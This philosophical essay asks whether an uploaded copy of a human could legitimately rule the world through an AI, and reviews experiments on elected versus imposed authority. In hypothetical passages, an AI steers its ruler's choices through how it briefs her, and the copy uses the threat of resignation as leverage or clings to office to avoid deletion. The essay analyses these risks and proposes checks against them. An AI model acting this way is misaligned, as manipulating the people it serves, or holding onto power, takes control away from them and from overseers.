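More copies make this worse. Electing someone to one office does not create a thousand offices, so the treaty would have to say which copy decides when they disagree. Any recall would also have to remove every copy, because removing one would leave the other 999 in office.

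The copy may also change. If it runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, its five-year term would last 5,000 years from its point of view, roughly as long as people have had writing. Judges can change their minds and stay in office, but they do so over a few decades, among colleagues who can watch it happen. Voters who chose Ada for her character have much less reason to accept what her copy becomes over 5,000 years.

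Counting the term in the copy's own time would end it in less than two days. Engineers could instead restart the copy regularly from the original scan, as Forethought's study envisages for questions that arise later. That prevents drift, but a copy that is repeatedly reset can't learn from having closed the bay. They could also let it run and remove it if its answers moved too far from the original's, though this test could remove a copy because it had grown morally. Running it at close to human speed and holding frequent renewal votes looks safer. People could then judge the copy as it was at each vote, as far as they could see it, but they would lose much of the speed that made a copy attractive.

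### An AI that briefs its own ruler

The AI that takes Ada's orders also briefs her. She may close the bay if the briefing starts with the stock survey, but leave it open if it starts with the fisherman's debts. If 90% of her copies would close the bay after the first briefing and only 20% after the second, whoever chooses the briefing has more influence over the result than Ada does.

An AI that simply obeyed Ada's latest order would carry out orders she gave in anger and regretted the next day. If it didn't care what became of her, she would be easier for it to serve once she became suggestible. The AI might then decide what she ordered, even though she still gave every order.

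The AI could instead serve Ada as she would wish to be. It would then have to choose between the woman on the day of the scan, the copy today, and the person the copy might become after many good conversations. It could not ask her which to choose without influencing her. If it did this conscientiously, it would be working out Ada's extrapolated volition, which is not what people voted for. It might conclude that the best version of Ada would want everyone's wishes to count as much as her own, which would leave little reason to have started from her.

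An office-holder is easier to protect from manipulation than a private person, because the treaty can set the conditions under which her orders are valid. It could require two AI systems from rival suppliers to brief her separately, let reviewers read both briefings, and delay major orders for a week so that she could withdraw them. These rules would catch crude manipulation, but not manipulation by an AI that could also persuade the reviewers.

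### Whether the copy may refuse or resign

The copy may not be free to resign, as Cincinnatus was. The woman agreed to the scan and the copy remembers agreeing, but only the copy has to govern the world from inside a computer. If the copy is a person, the woman's agreement seems closer to volunteering someone else than to accepting a job herself. The copy would need to give its own consent and be able to withdraw it later.

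Restarts make that agreement easy to fake. Suppose a freshly started copy has a 10% chance of accepting the post, depending on small differences in how the engineers explain it. If they restart the copy after each refusal, they have about a 90% chance of getting a yes within 22 attempts. The copy that said yes would sincerely believe it had volunteered. Regular restarts during the term would also erase any reasons it had found for leaving, and the people who controlled the restarts would in effect control the office.

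A right to resign would protect other people as well, since a copy that noticed itself changing for the worse could step down before anyone else saw the problem. But if the hospitals stopped running when the copy resigned, it could threaten to resign unless it got its way, which would give it more power than any clause in the treaty. A council should therefore be ready to take over the same day, so that the hospitals keep running if the copy leaves.

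If the engineers delete the copy when it leaves office, voting to recall it will feel like voting for an execution. Decent people will hesitate, and the copy will have a very strong motive to stay in power. The treaty could avoid this by letting a retired copy go on living on a computer with no connection to the AI.

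## What experiments and surveys show about accepting a ruler

Even a well-drafted treaty would work badly if most people ignored Ada's orders. Experiments and surveys can help predict whether they would. These studies measure how willing people are to cooperate with a ruler and whether they believe she has the right to rule, which is called perceived legitimacy, but they can't show whether she actually has that right. For example, if nine in ten fishermen cooperated more readily with a ruler they had elected, Locke would still ask whether the tenth had consented to her rule.

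But some of the philosophers' arguments rest on predictions about behaviour. Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out that who governs may affect what a government can achieve, since crews might ignore an excellent quota if nobody had consulted them. Researchers have tested very similar claims.

### Elected and random monitors

In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives play a variant of the public goods game. In this game, as F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) describes it, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter usually doubles the pot and shares it equally among all the players. In a group of ten, a player who puts in 100 shillings adds 200 to the pot but gets only 20 of it back. Each player does better by keeping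 the money, although everyone would be richer if everyone contributed.

Some groups of farmers elected a monitor with the power to punish, and others received one chosen at random. The farmers responded more to the elected monitors. A random draw favours nobody, yet that fairness was apparently not enough to give a monitor the same influence. But elections tend to pick different people than lotteries do, such as members the others already trust, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the effect came from voting and how much from who won.

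A companion paper, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, combined such games with observations of 1,541 farmers in 50 communities. According to The Living Library's *NSF-funded Research on Elections and Cooperation*, the farmers also cooperated more in their real organisations when they saw their leaders as more legitimate. The samples are so similar that they probably come from the same fieldwork, so the second paper is not an independent replication. Cause and effect are also harder to separate outside the game, because a leader who gets good prices for the crop may earn both respect and cooperation.

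### The same rule, voted in or imposed

A group that votes for a rule may obey it because many of its members like the rule, rather than because they voted on it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 276 undergraduates at Brown University in the United States. Groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two players who both cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who both defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other earned 10, so each player earned more by defecting whatever the other did.

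After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine would cut the defector's 60 points to 48, just below what he could earn by cooperating. A computer then randomly determined whether each group's votes would count. If they didn't, it also randomly determined whether the group would face the fine. Because everyone had voted, the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group's vote had imposed it. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round with the fine in force.

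| How the student had voted | Fine voted in | Fine imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Students who wanted the fine cooperated 24 percentage points more when the vote had decided the matter, but the vote made no difference among those who had opposed it. This suggests that an election might not reconcile the fisherman to a ruler he voted against, though only 17 students had lost such a vote. A few rounds later, the losers did cooperate more than opponents of an imposed fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but the difference faded before the end.

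The researchers also separated the effect of the rule from the effect of voting for it. Groups that voted for the fine cooperated about 55 points more than groups that voted it down. The fine itself accounted for about 36 of those points, having chosen it for 14, and differences between the people in the groups for 4. An instrumentalist can fairly say that the rule's content had more than twice the effect of the procedure, but 14 points is still a large effect for a procedure that didn't change the rule.

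Part of the explanation might be reassurance. Even with the fine, cooperating is risky. If a partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating pays better only when

50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above about 94%. A successful vote might convince people that the others will cooperate. In some sessions, groups whose votes the computer had ignored learned whether a majority had wanted the fine, and this did not change their behaviour. So knowing what the others wanted doesn't seem to be enough.

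Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) reanalysed the experiment by another method in *The Democracy Effect*, including the sessions with this extra information. They estimated that choosing the fine by vote raised cooperation from 48% to 61%. If voting made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Without the extra sessions, the figure is 7%. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence of an effect.

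In an experiment with 216 students at the University of York, voting on how to be paid had no clear effect on how many sums students got right. The students spent twenty minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on the pay scheme, and a computer chose for the others. When the computer chose, students paid per correct answer got 41 right on average, compared with 21 for those on the flat fee. Having voted added about 3.5 correct answers for students paid per correct answer, but the uncertainty ranges from about two fewer to nine more, so the experiment rules out only a large effect.

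The York experiment used a different task from the one at Brown, so its result isn't a failed replication. At York, each student's pay depended only on their own work, whereas at Brown the best choice depended on what a partner would do. The researchers suggest that voting may matter mainly when the best choice depends on what others do. If so, an election might make crews more willing to observe Ada's fishing quota, which is worth observing only if other crews do too, but it might do little to make a patient take his tablets.

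### When an imposed authority does better

Voting can also leave a group without the rules it needs. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups based on how they played a public goods game. Each group then played under an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the experimenters fixed the rules and set high punishments, even the uncooperative groups generally contributed as the rules required. When the groups could vote on how the institution developed, the uncooperative ones failed.

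This is the best laboratory evidence here for Ada's defender, since the people who most need a rule may be the least likely to adopt it. But the experimenters imposed known rules rather than a person who could decide each case as she thought best, so the result supports a strict fishing treaty at least as much as it does Ada.

People may also be willing to hand over power if they can choose who gets it. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players give one another their power to punish. Groups in which everybody kept that power failed to stop free riding, while groups whose members could transfer it sustained cooperation. Cooperative players who didn't punish anyone gave their power to others who would. As in Hobbes's account of the state, the punishers' power came from the people they might punish.

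Experiments that simply give one person all the power have had less encouraging results. According to a summary of earlier research in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, punishment by peers has generally worked better than punishment by a central authority, except where the group elected the authority. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, one player in each group of five could punish the other four over 30 rounds. When information about contributions was unreliable, giving one player this power ended the perverse punishments that players inflict on one another but did not increase cooperation. Ada's AI would give her much better information than that player had, so she might do better.

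The authority's motives matter too. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people punish, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from punishing. Ada doesn't want to enrich herself, but a fisherman may still wonder whether the laboratory's investors gain when the bay closes.

Leaders can also win willing cooperation without elections. *Elections and Collective Action* notes that many communities in developing countries rely on unelected traditional leaders. One explanation is that these leaders can appeal to custom and long-established norms. This fits Hume's view that rulers gain much of their authority over time, and it offers little help to a new ruler.

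### Wanting to decide for oneself

Someone might want to make a decision even when another person would make it just as well. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studies how much people value the right to decide, apart from what it brings them. Suppose the fisherman would rather earn 95 by choosing his own fishing grounds than 100 by letting Ada choose. If risk and effort are the same either way, the right to choose is worth at least 5 to him. An instrumentalist can count the loss of that right as a disadvantage of Ada's rule.

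How much people mind losing the right to decide may depend on how they share the decision. In experiments with teams, those that reached decisions smoothly valued that right much less than individuals did, and often not measurably at all. Teams that had difficulty agreeing valued it highly. People in a divided world might therefore resent losing their say more than people in a harmonious village would, though this extrapolates far beyond a result about teams.

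Interpreting this kind of evidence also requires Arneson's distinction between running your own life and running other people's. The fisherman may care a great deal about choosing where he fishes and very little about having one vote in eight billion on irrigation in another country. His wish to make his own choices is a reason for Ada to leave him alone where she can, but it doesn't show that he would feel much better about losing the bay to a worldwide majority than to her.

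### Fair treatment by a ruler nobody chose

Psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey largely because they regard authorities and their procedures as proper, not only because they benefit. His best-known study drew on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses Tyler's work to argue that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when officials explain themselves clearly, listen, treat everyone alike and show respect. Interviews leave some doubt about causation, since people inclined to obey may also be inclined to describe the police as fair.

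Ada's copy could do everything on Tyler's list, and the fisherman might well accept the closure more readily afterwards, but he would have been heard without getting a vote. This research measures procedural justice more by how an authority treats people than by how it came to be in charge.

An authority can also gain acceptance by adopting the forms of law. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which evidence of legality made respondents see policies as more legitimate, even a controversial one such as online censorship. The effect occurred without guaranteed rights or independent courts, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Ada's laboratory could probably gain some acceptance in the same way by publishing a rulebook. Williams's warning about acceptance produced by power itself would then apply.

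### Aligned and still not accepted

Abiri's main claim is that an AI can be aligned, meaning that it safely pursues the right objectives, without being legitimate. An AI is legitimate in Abiri's sense if the people who live under it believe that somebody had the right to set those objectives. We have called this perceived legitimacy. The public could therefore reject the rule of even a "perfectly benevolent AI". Ada is in this situation if the fisherman and most of his neighbours refuse to accept her.

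Abiri's evidence is the history of social media. Platforms let far more people publish and made it easier for them to organise. Yet the public came to ask why a handful of companies should decide who could say what, and the companies risked losing users and facing stricter regulation. Meta responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri argues that such bodies can make how a company uses its power more acceptable, but can't justify the company having that power at all.

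Social media is an imperfect test because people also blamed the platforms for spreading lies and harming children, so some of the anger may have been about bad results rather than who was in charge. Billions of people also kept using the platforms, which might mean that they accepted them or only that their friends were there. The case makes it plausible that people can use a service and benefit from it without accepting it. It doesn't show how people would react to an AI that had cured their children and made no serious mistakes.

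Abiri recommends that institutions people already recognise make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms and give everyone a real chance to challenge decisions. This is sensible advice for a government that wants cooperation. It is also a reason for Ada's laboratory to have gone to a parliament first, though a strict consent theorist would ask for more than a parliament's approval.

### What a poll would have to ask

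Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people in many countries whether "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" is a good way to govern. People who answer "very good" are probably picturing a leader from their own country who shares their opinions. Their answer doesn't show that they would accept a foreign woman they had never heard of, much less a copy of her that might never die.

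Polls about AI can mislead in similar ways. People may want a ban on building superintelligence, but that is weak evidence of whom they would trust to run one. They may also prefer an AI to their local politicians because they think badly of the politicians. Suppose a poll asks who should control an AI, and 40% choose an international body, 35% their own government and 25% the company that built it. A newspaper could report that the public wants international control, although 60% chose something else.

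The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before development goes ahead, so somebody may have to decide what poll result would count as buy-in. A useful poll on Ada would describe how she came to power, what she could decide, how people could remove her and what the realistic alternatives were. It would ask separately whether people thought she had a right to rule, whether they would obey her and whether they would vote to keep her. The fisherman might say that she had no right to rule but that he would obey her, because he was afraid of losing his boat.

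### From a group of four to the whole world

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that their results may be most useful for small settings such as villages and firms. In their groups of four, one student's vote would change the result three times in eight if the other three students were each equally likely to vote either way. In a world election, one person's vote would almost never change the result. If voting increases cooperation because people feel they made the decision, the effect might largely disappear at that scale.

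The stakes were also small. The Brown sessions lasted little more than half an hour and paid about $25 on average, and nobody had to live under the fine afterwards. People might resent an imposed ruler much more when she controls their livelihood, or they might grow used to her, as people have grown used to many governments they never chose. Such a short experiment with such small stakes can't settle which is more likely.

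The experiments also differ from Ada's case because chance, not merit, selected the unelected monitors in Uganda and the imposed fines at Brown. Nobody told the farmers that a monitor was chosen as the wisest person available. A closer test would let players watch an excellent monitor appointed by an outsider and a mediocre one elected by the group, and compare how much they cooperated with each. If they cooperated more with the excellent monitor, Ada's defender would have better evidence than any of these experiments provides.

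Even that result would not answer Simmons's, Estlund's or Pettit's objections to Ada, because none of them depends on how many people cooperate with her. Wall and Mill do make empirical claims, Wall about whether unequal power leads people to look down on one another and Mill about whether good despots make people passive, but counting how often players cooperate doesn't test either claim.

These findings affect Arneson's view most, because he would give power to whoever produces the best results, and results depend partly on cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that crews behave like the students in the Brown reanalysis, so that 48% follow a quota Ada imposes and 61% follow one they voted for. An elected council's quota could then save about a fifth fewer fish per compliant crew than Ada's and still save as many overall. The council would lose this advantage if Ada's AI could stop every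 boat that broke the rules.
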